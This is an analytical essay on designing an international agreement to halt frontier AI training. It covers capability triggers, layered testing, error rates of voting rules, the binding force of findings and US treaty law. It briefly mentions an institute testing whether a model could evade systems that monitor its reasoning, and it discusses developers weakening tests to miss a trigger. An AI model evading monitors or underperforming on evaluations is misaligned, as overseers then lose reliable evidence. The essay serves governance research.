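If the reports conflict and the international body needs a week for its own retest, the finding comes on day 28 or day 21. Testing and waiting take up nearly all of this time. Stopping could take much less than a day. OpenAI announced on 18 November that it can cut off a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

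The seven days for the developer's tests may be optimistic. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its warning about GPT-6 Astra to a finding. At that pace, the sequential chain would produce a finding on day 39 and the overlapping one on day 30, because the international body would still be waiting for the developer's report. The body should therefore have the right to proceed without the report once the developer's deadline has passed.

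A provisional halt would make the delay less dangerous. A 14-day halt starting with the warning on day 1 would end on day 15, after the overlapping chain's finding on day 14 but before the sequential chain's on day 21. It would also end before any retest finished, so the drafters would have to make the halt last about three weeks.

### Developers as judges of their own models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company promised to test the model with government agencies and safety organisations. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

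OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

The evidence was open to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's own experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but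 Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited Irregular's result, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI adopted the more cautious reading, which counts in its favour, but no outsider could have required it to do so.

Under the framework, OpenAI's staff compile the test results for a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI decides whether a model warrants outside testing, so the second layer of the chain depends on the developer.

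If OpenAI finds that a model has reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the framework requires it to stop further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI writes that standard and judges whether it has met it. After delaying parts of the training in August, OpenAI announced in a single post on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Release began on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers.

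OpenAI can also change the standard. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the warning about Astra, still described the revision as future work. The framework also lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. This provision is understandable for a company facing competition, but in an international agreement it would let one developer's breach loosen the limits on the others.

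Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. The first finding required safeguards but not a halt, and the company launched the model on 22 September. Here too, the developer had set the thresholds and decided whether its model met them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the British institute was reportedly not going to test the model before its release.

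### A national institute that depends on permission

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models on 95 hacking challenges since 2023. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the hardest group and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Even if each model had made one attempt at all 95 challenges, the standard error at these rates would be about 5 percentage points, and the hardest group is smaller, so chance could easily explain the gap of about 3 points. But the institute can give the same test to different companies' models, which no developer can do with its rivals' unreleased models.

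It does not declare that a trigger has been reached or order halts. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, it was careful not to present its first report on AI trends, published in December 2025, as a set of policy recommendations.

An institute with access to a model may still not have enough time to test it. Before Astra's release, the institute studied whether the model could evade systems that monitor its reasoning. It could not complete the tests in which Astra acts on its own over many steps, and it told OpenAI that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A treaty deadline for the second layer should therefore be counted from the day the institute has working access, and an institute that runs out of time should report "not determined" so that nobody mistakes an unfinished test for clearance.

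The institute also needs the companies' consent and, in practice, the US government's. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, and said that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

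The request may not be why the institute never received Mythos 5.1. LBC links the two, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. The institute still had some access, since it tested Astra before release.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that this access still depends on voluntary agreements. When asked whether the arrangement with the United States would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing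 Trump Policy*.

The American official said the reason for going first was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. An agreement could allow for this by giving the host state's institute a head start of, for example, three days, after which the others would get access automatically. If the host state's review had no time limit, that state could decide whether anyone else ever tests the model. A three-day head start would move the finding in the overlapping budget from day 14 to day 17.

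National institutes have a network of their own, but it lacks the authority to serve as a third layer. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan but not China, founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. They have not given the network authority to make findings about particular models, or the authority to pause development that Scholefield and colleagues propose.

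### Combining three results

The error rates given earlier for three institutes also apply if the developer, the institute and the international body each give the model the 40-task test independently. Those rates are calculated from the error rates of a single test. The chance of a false alarm, *f*, is about 0.316 for a model with a true success rate of 45%, and the chance of a miss, *m*, is about 0.213 for a model with a true success rate of 55%.

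If any one tester can trigger the halt, a false alarm needs only one mistaken result, but a miss needs three:

False alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)³ ≈ 0.68, and miss = *m*³ ≈ 0.01.

If all three must agree, the formulas change places:

False alarm = *f*³ ≈ 0.03, and miss = 1 − (1 − *m*)³ ≈ 0.51.

If two of three are enough, an error needs at least two mistaken results:

False alarm = 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ ≈ 0.24, and miss = 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ ≈ 0.12.

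These figures assume that everyone tries equally hard to draw out the model's ability. A developer could choose tools with which a model that can solve 55% of the tasks solves only 45%, and truthfully report the lower result. The developer's national institute might use the same tools.

| Rule | False alarm, all use good tools | Miss, all use good tools | Miss, developer uses weak tools | Miss, developer and home institute use weak tools |
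|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 68% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Two of three | 24% | 12% | 27% | 56% |
| All three | 3% | 51% | 80% | 92% |

A two-of-three rule seems a sensible compromise when the testers are honest and careful, but it fails when the developer and its home institute share an interest, because together they can outvote the international body.

A strict chain, in which each layer passes a case upward only when its own test reaches the mark, is even worse. All three layers must agree, so the chain misses about half of the models with a true rate of 55%, even if nobody holds back. Each added layer makes the chain more likely to miss a dangerous model, although drafters might think of it as another safeguard.

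One remedy is to use the lower layers as filters. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A first test that is easy to pass can therefore be used to clear harmless models, and a more convincing test can be used to judge the rest. If the developer and the institute each send a case upward at 17 successes in 40, and the international body then requires 200 in 400, the chance of a miss falls to about 10% and the chance of a false alarm to about 1%.

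A still better arrangement would let any one of the three start a provisional halt at 20 successes, but make the finding depend on the 400-task test. The chance of a miss is then about 3%, and the chance of a confirmed false alarm is just under 2%. However, this would provisionally halt 68% of models with a true rate of 45%. Developers would resent that, though they would probably still prefer it to a lasting halt based on one tester's result.

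All of this depends on the testers making different mistakes. If a flaw in shared testing software had a 20% chance of making a model that should score 55% perform like a 45% model for every tester, the any-one rule would miss it about 7% of the time instead of 1%. At least one layer should therefore write its own tasks and testing software.

### Getting past a silent layer

A layer can stop a case from reaching the international body without reporting anything false. In the running example, a model reaches the trigger if it solves at least 20 of 40 tasks. The developer counted 18 successes, its home institute 19 and the rival institute 23. In a strict chain, the case would end with the developer, because its count is below 20. The international body would never receive the rival institute's count, because that institute is not part of the chain.

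An agreement can prevent this by letting any recognised institute report directly to the international body. The body would then have the rival's result within a day and could order the 160-task retest, which supported a finding when run with the rival's tools. A rival could abuse this route by sending many doubtful reports. Requiring test records with each report would make that harder and let the body reject weak cases quickly.

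Employees are another source of information, and they may know about a test that the company has decided not to run. At OpenAI, they can request a summary of test results and raise concerns inside the company. An agreement could let them send the same information to the international body and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

The agreement also has to specify how a missing result counts. Under a two-of-three rule with equally good tools, a developer whose model has a true rate of 55% faces an 88% chance of a halt if it reports its test honestly. If a missing result counts as "not reached", a halt requires both of the other parties to find that the trigger has been reached, and the chance drops to 62%. If it counts as "reached", the chance rises to 95%, so only this second rule removes the developer's incentive to withhold its result.

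OpenAI uses a similar default for its own monitoring. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Halting training costs much more than pausing one task, so an international agreement would need a longer deadline, but it could also put the burden of resolving the doubt on the developer.

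### Accepting another institute's result

Under mutual recognition, institutes accept each other's results without repeating the tests. If three institutes each tested one model a month from each of twelve companies, they would run 432 tests a year. Full recognition would reduce that to 144.

But full recognition also means that one test replaces three, so the chances of error return to 32% and 21%. If the home institute always does the testing, its government's interest affects every result. The United States and China would each give up a second opinion on the other's results, where they most want one.

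Recognition also requires agreement on what makes a good test. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, explain that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries transfer poorly to AI because they rely on engineers being able to specify in advance how a system might fail. Based on the workshop discussion, they recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. Under a halt agreement, every member state could see the scores, recognised institutes could also see the test records, and only the international body could see the sealed tasks.

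Governments are divided over common standards. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants one set of global principles for frontier AI and plans to make the issue the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, LBC reports. Trump opposes international regulation, but an agreement on test methods alone would require a smaller concession from him. The US and China might at least discuss such an agreement in their dialogue.

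States could begin by recognising only clear results. In the 40-task test, an institute could accept another's count if it was 12 or lower, or 28 or higher. A model with a true rate of 55% would score 12 or lower only about once in 800 tests, and one with a true rate of 45% would score 28 or higher just as rarely. A count from 13 to 27 would need two more tests by other institutes. If one result in ten fell in that range, the three institutes would run about 173 tests a year. They could also repeat a few clear results at random, to discourage institutes from reporting falsely low counts. The developer's 18, the home institute's 19 and the rival's 23 all fall in the middle range, so no institute would have to accept another's count.

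## Binding findings and recommendations

Suppose the inspectorate has retested the model and signed a finding that the model has reached the trigger. Whether training stops then depends on what the agreement requires of those who receive the finding. The agreement could let a government ignore the finding, require the developer to obey it the same day, or set a rule between these extremes.

### Six degrees of legal force

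| Form | What it requires | If a state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Published opinion | Nothing; the deciding body makes its conclusion public | Training continues |
| Recommendation | States should consider halting but may decline without giving reasons | Training continues |
| Recommendation with a duty to explain | Each state must halt or publish its reasons by a deadline | Training continues, but the state has broken the agreement |
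| Finding with an opt-out | Every state must halt unless it rejects the finding within a set time | The finding binds the state |
| Finding that binds all members | Every member must accept the finding and halt | The state is in breach, but its developers may still be free to train |
| Order to a developer | The company itself must stop | The company must still stop |

The biggest change comes with the opt-out, because a state can then no longer avoid a duty to halt by staying silent. An opt-out therefore works well against stalling but poorly against a determined frontier state. Under the whaling convention, a government can escape a new restriction by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected in time to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so the moratorium does not bind it. An opt-out gives a state much the same freedom as a self-judging clause, but only until the deadline for objecting.

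### What six companies signed in September 2026

A voluntary promise has less legal force than any of the duties in the table. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long and describes four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

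1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and deployment, including in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of the four layers sets a capability trigger or requires a company to stop training. An auditor might conclude that a model has a dangerous ability, but the report would go to the company's own board. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could judge similar models by different standards.

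The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". American law forbids deceptive business practices, so a regulator might be able to act against a company that falsely claimed to have the controls. That would punish the false claim but not stop a training run. All six companies are American, and their Chinese competitors have promised nothing.

According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. An executive order issued the same day called for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, by 28 November. A law on frontier models would need such a definition, but the definition alone would not restrain the companies. METR's evaluators at Anthropic resemble the third layer,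 but Anthropic had committed to admitting such evaluators before it signed the accord, so their arrival is weak evidence that the accord changed its behaviour.

### How a binding finding reaches a company

International agreements normally bind states, not companies. A binding finding would usually reach a developer in three steps:

1. **Treaty duty:** the agreement obliges the state to halt training after a finding.
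2. **National law:** a statute forbids training after a finding, or gives a regulator the power to forbid it.
3. **Regulator's order:** the regulator tells the developer what to stop and by when.

Without the second step, the developer breaks no law even if its conduct puts the state in breach of its promise to other states. The European Union has a shorter route for some purposes, because the Commission can use its powers over AI developers directly. Elsewhere, each state would have to pass its own law, ideally before it joins. A developer could still challenge the regulator's order in court, and a judge might suspend the order while considering the case. If a halt is meant to begin within 24 hours, the law would have to limit such suspensions.

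### Medellín and the meaning of "self-executing"

The United States is the hardest case. It has most of the world's AI computing capacity, and its courts have declined to enforce international decisions when no American statute made them enforceable.

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The authorities had not told him that he could ask his consulate for help, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then declared that state courts would comply.

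The justices accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the ruling, but held that neither the ruling nor the President's declaration was enforceable federal law. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future political action, and noted that the clause does not use "shall" or "must". Congress had passed no law to carry out such rulings, and the President could not make one alone. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*.

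The U.S. Supreme Court calls a treaty self-executing if it automatically becomes federal law on ratification. A halt rule, as described earlier, is self-executing if a test result triggers a halt with no further decision. An agreement can have either feature without the other. Suppose a treaty requires training to stop within 24 hours of a model succeeding at 20 of 40 tasks, but it needs legislation that Congress has not passed. No international body would have to vote after the test, but an American developer could keep training. Another treaty might become federal law on ratification and still require a vote on whether a trigger has been reached each time.

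Drafters should therefore avoid "undertakes to comply". Stronger verbs would help, but a halt law passed in advance would be much safer. Congress could still repeal that law, because a later federal statute overrides a treaty inside the United States. If it did so during a dispute, the country would be in breach of the treaty, but its developers could resume.

### Methyl bromide and later decisions

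A body set up by the agreement would make the trigger finding years after ratification. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, dealt with a similar problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and using methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that its members agreed on at later meetings. In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could come from new production or imports. They added that governments should take existing stocks into account. The US environmental regulator permitted the full amount of new supply, although the country's stockpile was apparently at least as large as its whole allowance. An environmental group sued, arguing that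 the regulator had ignored the members' conditions.

The group lost because the members' decisions "are not 'law'" that an American court can enforce. The judges called the relevant clause an "agreement to agree". They reasoned that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think American law had changed. Treating the decisions as law could mean that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, or had let its members amend a treaty without the Senate. The court chose a reading that avoided these constitutional questions.

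A halt agreement might fare better if its trigger is precise. The Protocol did not specify the details of the exemption, so the members decided them. If a halt treaty specifies the tasks, the tools and the pass mark, the deciding body only has to establish a fact. The MIRI draft's phrase "worrisome capabilities" leaves much more to decide. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". He left open whether American courts must enforce rulings from a tribunal whose authority the United States has accepted. *Medellin* later held that the treaties in that case did not make International Court of Justice rulings automatically enforceable in American courts, but the justices added that a promise to abide by an international ruling can be an ordinary treaty obligation if it is consistent with the Constitution.

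The ozone law also contains a more promising method. Members can make certain "adjustments" to the Protocol without a new ratification, and Congress defined the Protocol to include them. Congress could similarly define a halt agreement to include trigger findings made under it. For the methyl bromide phase-out, though, Congress tied the regulator to the schedule in force on 21 October 1998, so later meetings could not change the regulator's schedule on their own.

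A more cautious statute would have a named American official order the halt after an international finding. If the official could refuse, the constitutional risk would be smaller, but the United States would regain a veto. Requiring the official to obey would remove that veto but revive the doubt about delegated power, and only a court could settle how serious that doubt is.

Somebody would also need the right to sue if the official did nothing. The D.C. Circuit let the environmental group sue because the regulator's expert put the added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at about 1 in 129,000, which implied a few cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Nobody can calculate the risk from one AI training run with similar confidence, so the halt statute should state who may sue.

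### What recommendations can offer

States would probably join an advisory agreement more readily than a binding one. Even the Trump administration might accept a duty to receive a finding and answer it. But a halt depends on the frontier states, and if they join because they expect to ignore the advice, their membership would make the agreement look more successful without making a halt more likely.

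Experts may also speak more freely if their advice does not automatically stop anyone's work. A scientist who sees a 40% chance that a model has reached the trigger might hesitate to vote for a halt but would report the 40%. This argument is only partly convincing, because the pressure on experts depends on how much influence others expect them to have. If governments always followed a panel's advice, developers would have as much reason to lobby its members as if it were binding. Members whose advice was rarely followed might exaggerate to get attention.

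The best argument for recommendations is that they leave political leaders free to weigh the wider harms and accountable for the decision. Leaders can also use that freedom to delay quietly. A duty to explain makes such delay harder, though a government could cite secret intelligence that outsiders could not check.

### Why each state waits for the other

The argument for binding findings is that a state loses by halting alone. In the two-state game described earlier, if the rival halts with probability *x*, continuing is worth 1 − *x* more than halting.

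Now suppose that defying a finding brings a penalty *K*, and that the other members detect the defiance and impose the penalty with probability *q*. Halting is the better choice when

*qK* > 1 − *x*.

If *x* is 50% and *q* is 60%, the penalty must exceed 0.83 units, more than a quarter of the 3 units that a state gets when both hold back. If a binding duty makes each state 90% confident that the other will stop, a penalty of 0.17 is enough. Legal force can therefore help both by justifying a penalty and by raising each state's confidence that the other will stop. A binding finding that nobody enforces only raises confidence, and with these payoffs a state would still do slightly better by continuing unless it were certain that its rival would stop.

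### One finding in Washington and Beijing

In the running example, suppose the model's developer is American, the rival institute is Chinese, and a finding halts frontier training in both countries. After retesting the model with the rival's tools, the inspectorate put the probability that it meets the mark at about 96%. The agreement counts results obtained with any available tools and requires a probability of at least 75%, so the officer signs the finding.

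Under a recommendation with a duty to explain, both governments have seven days to halt training or publish their reasons for continuing. Washington points out that the developer's own tools gave a probability of only 17%. Beijing announces that it will stop as soon as the Americans do. Both statements are true and both governments have complied with the agreement, but training continues in both countries. Drafters could rule out "the other side has not stopped" as a reason, but a government could easily find another.

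If the finding binds all members and both countries have passed the necessary laws, each regulator must order its developers to stop at the same hour. Washington can no longer rely on the 17%, because the agreement counts the better tools. Washington can still break the agreement, so Beijing would want the right to let its developers resume if inspectors cannot confirm the American halt within a few days.

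The next table uses invented compliance rates, with each state independently complying with half of all recommendations and 90% of binding findings. The chances of a finding come from the 160-task test with a pass mark of 80.

| Legal force | Both states stop, true rate 55% | Both states stop, true rate 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with a duty to explain | 23% | 3% |
| Finding that binds all members | 74% | Just under 10% |

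Recommendations lead to fewer mistaken halts here only because governments ignore so many findings, both correct and mistaken. Recommendations would work better if governments could tell which findings were mistaken and ignored only those. To do that, governments would need independent evidence and a willingness to follow it against their own interests.

### Whether treaties work

Most of this argument assumes that legal duties change what states do, which the evidence only partly supports. In the largest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and found 224. The 82 studies that reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically covered 53 treaties.

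Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects, but the team found no measurable progress from treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters or the sea. Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, describes this in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific sanction or other consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

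That last result counts against a duty to explain, which relies on publicity. But the review compares treaties with and without enforcement mechanisms, not binding findings with recommendations. States also decide which treaties have these mechanisms, and those that accept sanctions may already have intended to comply. Adding sanctions to a halt agreement might then achieve less than the comparison suggests. Treaties with no measured effect may still have had one, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some of the treaties rigorously enough.

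The usual sanctions would also be poorly suited to enforcing a halt. Poirier and Hoffman give the example of expulsion from a treaty body, but a frontier state that wanted to resume training might welcome expulsion. Financial penalties would have to outweigh the value of a lead in AI. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because a country can see a new tariff at once and respond with its own. A state cannot easily retaliate against a training run it has not detected, so inspections would have to come before penalties.

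The effects of treaties also appeared to fade. Studies found the largest effects at signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none when a treaty came into force, Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He takes this as evidence that treaties work through the attention and shared norms that negotiations produce. A halt agreement could go years without a finding that its trigger had been reached, and those early effects might be gone by the time it had to work. Regular tests and published results would at least keep officials and developers familiar with the procedure.

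### Trust to advise and trust to bind

Giving a panel's findings more legal force could make its judgment worse, because states will want more control over the members of a body that has more power over them. If the findings could stop a leading industry, governments would probably demand a say in the panel's appointments and perhaps in its wording. Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate scientific reports because of the conflict between political support and independence, even though neither report would bind anyone.

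A panel of scientists is therefore better suited to making recommendations. It would publish the probability that a model has reached the trigger, and each government would have to explain its response. An inspectorate's factual findings could be binding, so that no state could dispute its count, while a political body decided whether to order a halt. A council of states has the strongest claim to bind its members because they take part in its decisions, although its voting rule determines whether a single member can block a decision. A national AI institute could issue orders to domestic developers if national law allowed, but it could only advise other countries.

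Strong evidence reduces the need to make findings legally binding. Luca Righetti, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, suggests that researchers decide what result would persuade anyone, then design tests that could produce it. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create biological weapons. A government would find a clear result hard to explain away. But trials are slow, and this one would have to stop well before anyone made a weapon.

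An agreement can also require the test but leave its result advisory. The U.S. Supreme Court has distinguished agreeing to appear before a tribunal from agreeing to obey it. Frontier states could accept a binding duty to submit their models for testing and publish the scores, but decide for themselves whether to halt. This would give other states the evidence, which is the part they can least easily obtain themselves. After a few years of uneventful tests, governments might agree to make the findings binding, or they might learn which tests their own developers are likely to fail.

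## The place of states without frontier developers

Published test scores would be most useful to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. Nearly all of the UN's 193 members host no frontier developer. Their citizens face the same danger as Americans and Chinese if a deciding body misses a model that has reached the trigger, and they wait longer for new medicines and cheaper services if it raises a false alarm. Yet the MIRI draft lets other states join the Executive Council's discussions only by invitation and gives them no part in its decisions.

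### Who counts as affected

The usual argument for including states without frontier developers is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw how far it could extend. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

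The political philosopher Robert Goodin developed the all-affected principle furthest in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He noticed that who is affected by a vote often depends on its result (Lagerspetz, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, 2015). A finding that a model has reached the trigger harms its developer and customers, while a finding that it has not may endanger everyone else. Since the actual effects aren't known until after the vote, the voters have to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Goodin accepts that this would "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", though he admits that it is impractical.

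Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle to help them decide where to draw boundaries, and the answer "everyone" does not help with that. Drafters cannot use it to choose which states should sit on a council of 15. A larger council is also not necessarily closer to the ideal than a smaller one, because the reasons against including everyone may also count against the larger council.

Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people, as when a decision affects 1,000 people but a million unaffected people may vote on it too. Goodin's answer is that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz doubts that they would, since people often vote from prejudice or over trivial interests. Even if they did vote at random, a million votes would typically leave a margin of about 1,000, so the affected group would lose about 16% of the time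 even when it voted unanimously. This objection is weaker for a trigger meant to prevent a global catastrophe, because hardly anyone is unaffected. It still applies to a government that cares little about AI and would trade its vote for aid.

### A vote, a hearing or reasons

States can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray also mention a right to speak before a decision, and a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. Which of these fits depends on the task.

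Choosing the pass mark means weighing false alarms against misses, and the people who would suffer from either have a strong claim to vote on it. Goodin suggests something similar in his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), where outsiders might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. Being affected also gives a state good reason to want an accurate finding on whether a model solved 20 tasks under fair conditions, but it doesn't give the state any more knowledge of the test. For that finding, the principle therefore supports a hearing rather than a vote, in which the state can submit evidence and question the testers, and a duty to give reasons.

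If states vote on the pass mark, their votes need not be equal. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. About 80% of the world's people live outside the United States and China, but by Miailhe's estimate their countries have about 10% of AI computing capacity. These countries would get 80% of the votes if the weights followed the number of people a miss would endanger, and 10% if the weights followed the computing capacity a false alarm would idle. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, their share is (9 × 80% + 10%) / 10, or 73%. If the two count equally, it is 45%. States would therefore have to agree on how bad each error is before they could set the weights, but that is the question they would be voting on.

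Angell and Huseby also describe a scheme in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it freely among decisions. This would let a small state save its votes for the triggers it fears most, but a state with a frontier developer could save all of its votes for a case about that developer.

A rival principle gives the vote only to those whom a law binds. Under it, every member would have a vote, even though only frontier states have frontier training to stop. Every member would promise not to host such training during a halt, so the agreement would bind them all, even if it requires no change from most of them today. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) recommends treating this principle as one part of the all-affected principle, because it has serious difficulties of its own.

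*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises the more basic objection that arguments from the principle to global democracy do not make clear what is wrong with being affected. If the wrong is the danger itself, a vote is a weak remedy, because a state that votes for a halt and loses is as exposed as before. A low pass mark written into the agreement would protect that state better than a vote would.

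### Whether the main powers would obey

The main argument against giving these states votes is that the most powerful members will not obey a body that can outvote them. Maggi and Morelli model one version of this argument. The policy analyst Anton Leicht makes a blunter one, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. He argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. He thinks states without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI models within their borders.

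This is a serious argument against letting a majority of small states order a halt. It is much weaker against giving them a hearing or access to the evidence, since neither would let them outvote anyone. It also leaves out the cooperation that frontier states would need from others. If training stopped in the United States and China, a developer could try to move it to a third country, and a government that had no part in the agreement would have little reason to refuse the investment.

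### States with leverage

A few states have more to bargain with because they control steps in the production of AI chips. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe these chokepoints in a 2026 article in Mint. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be hard. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors.

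Fabrication is also concentrated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants needed to produce AI chips at fewer than 20. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would presumably oppose giving it a seat. The World Trade Organization avoids this problem by admitting separate customs territories, so Taiwan and China can both be members.

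These suppliers have little computing capacity themselves. According to Miailhe's article in The Korea Times, the European Union has about a twentieth of global capacity. That figure is best read as a rough proportion, because he gives no source for it and does not define capacity. Yet the EU is home to the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

Supply-chain leverage works slowly. Suppose a frontier state's computing capacity would otherwise double every year. If deliveries stopped, its capacity would be only about 6% lower after one month than it would have been, and 50% lower after a year. Withholding machines or chips therefore could not enforce a 24-hour halt order, but it could leave a state that defied the order for a long time with much less computing capacity. The leverage is also uneven, because Dutch export controls have long kept ASML's most advanced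 machines out of China. A threat to withhold them would put less new pressure on Beijing than on Washington.

The Berkeley professors would use the chokepoints for a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones, while states gradually retired the older chips. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, provided states first make a sufficiently complete count of existing chips. Continuing the pause would not require a finding that a trigger had been reached, but somebody would still have to decide when to begin it.

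*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states with chip export controls could use them to reinforce the safeguards of an international AI agency. If the Netherlands and Taiwan supplied chips only to countries that admitted the agency's inspectors, they would have some influence over the inspectorate without needing a vote. Scher and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chip supply chains within a small group of countries, which would make production easier to monitor but would also prevent any other state from gaining the same leverage.

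Schwab and colleagues point out that several sizeable economies could also influence developers by agreeing on requirements that AI systems must meet before governments buy them. However, a developer can often sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Purchasing rules also apply to sales, not training, so a company developing a model for its own research could ignore them.

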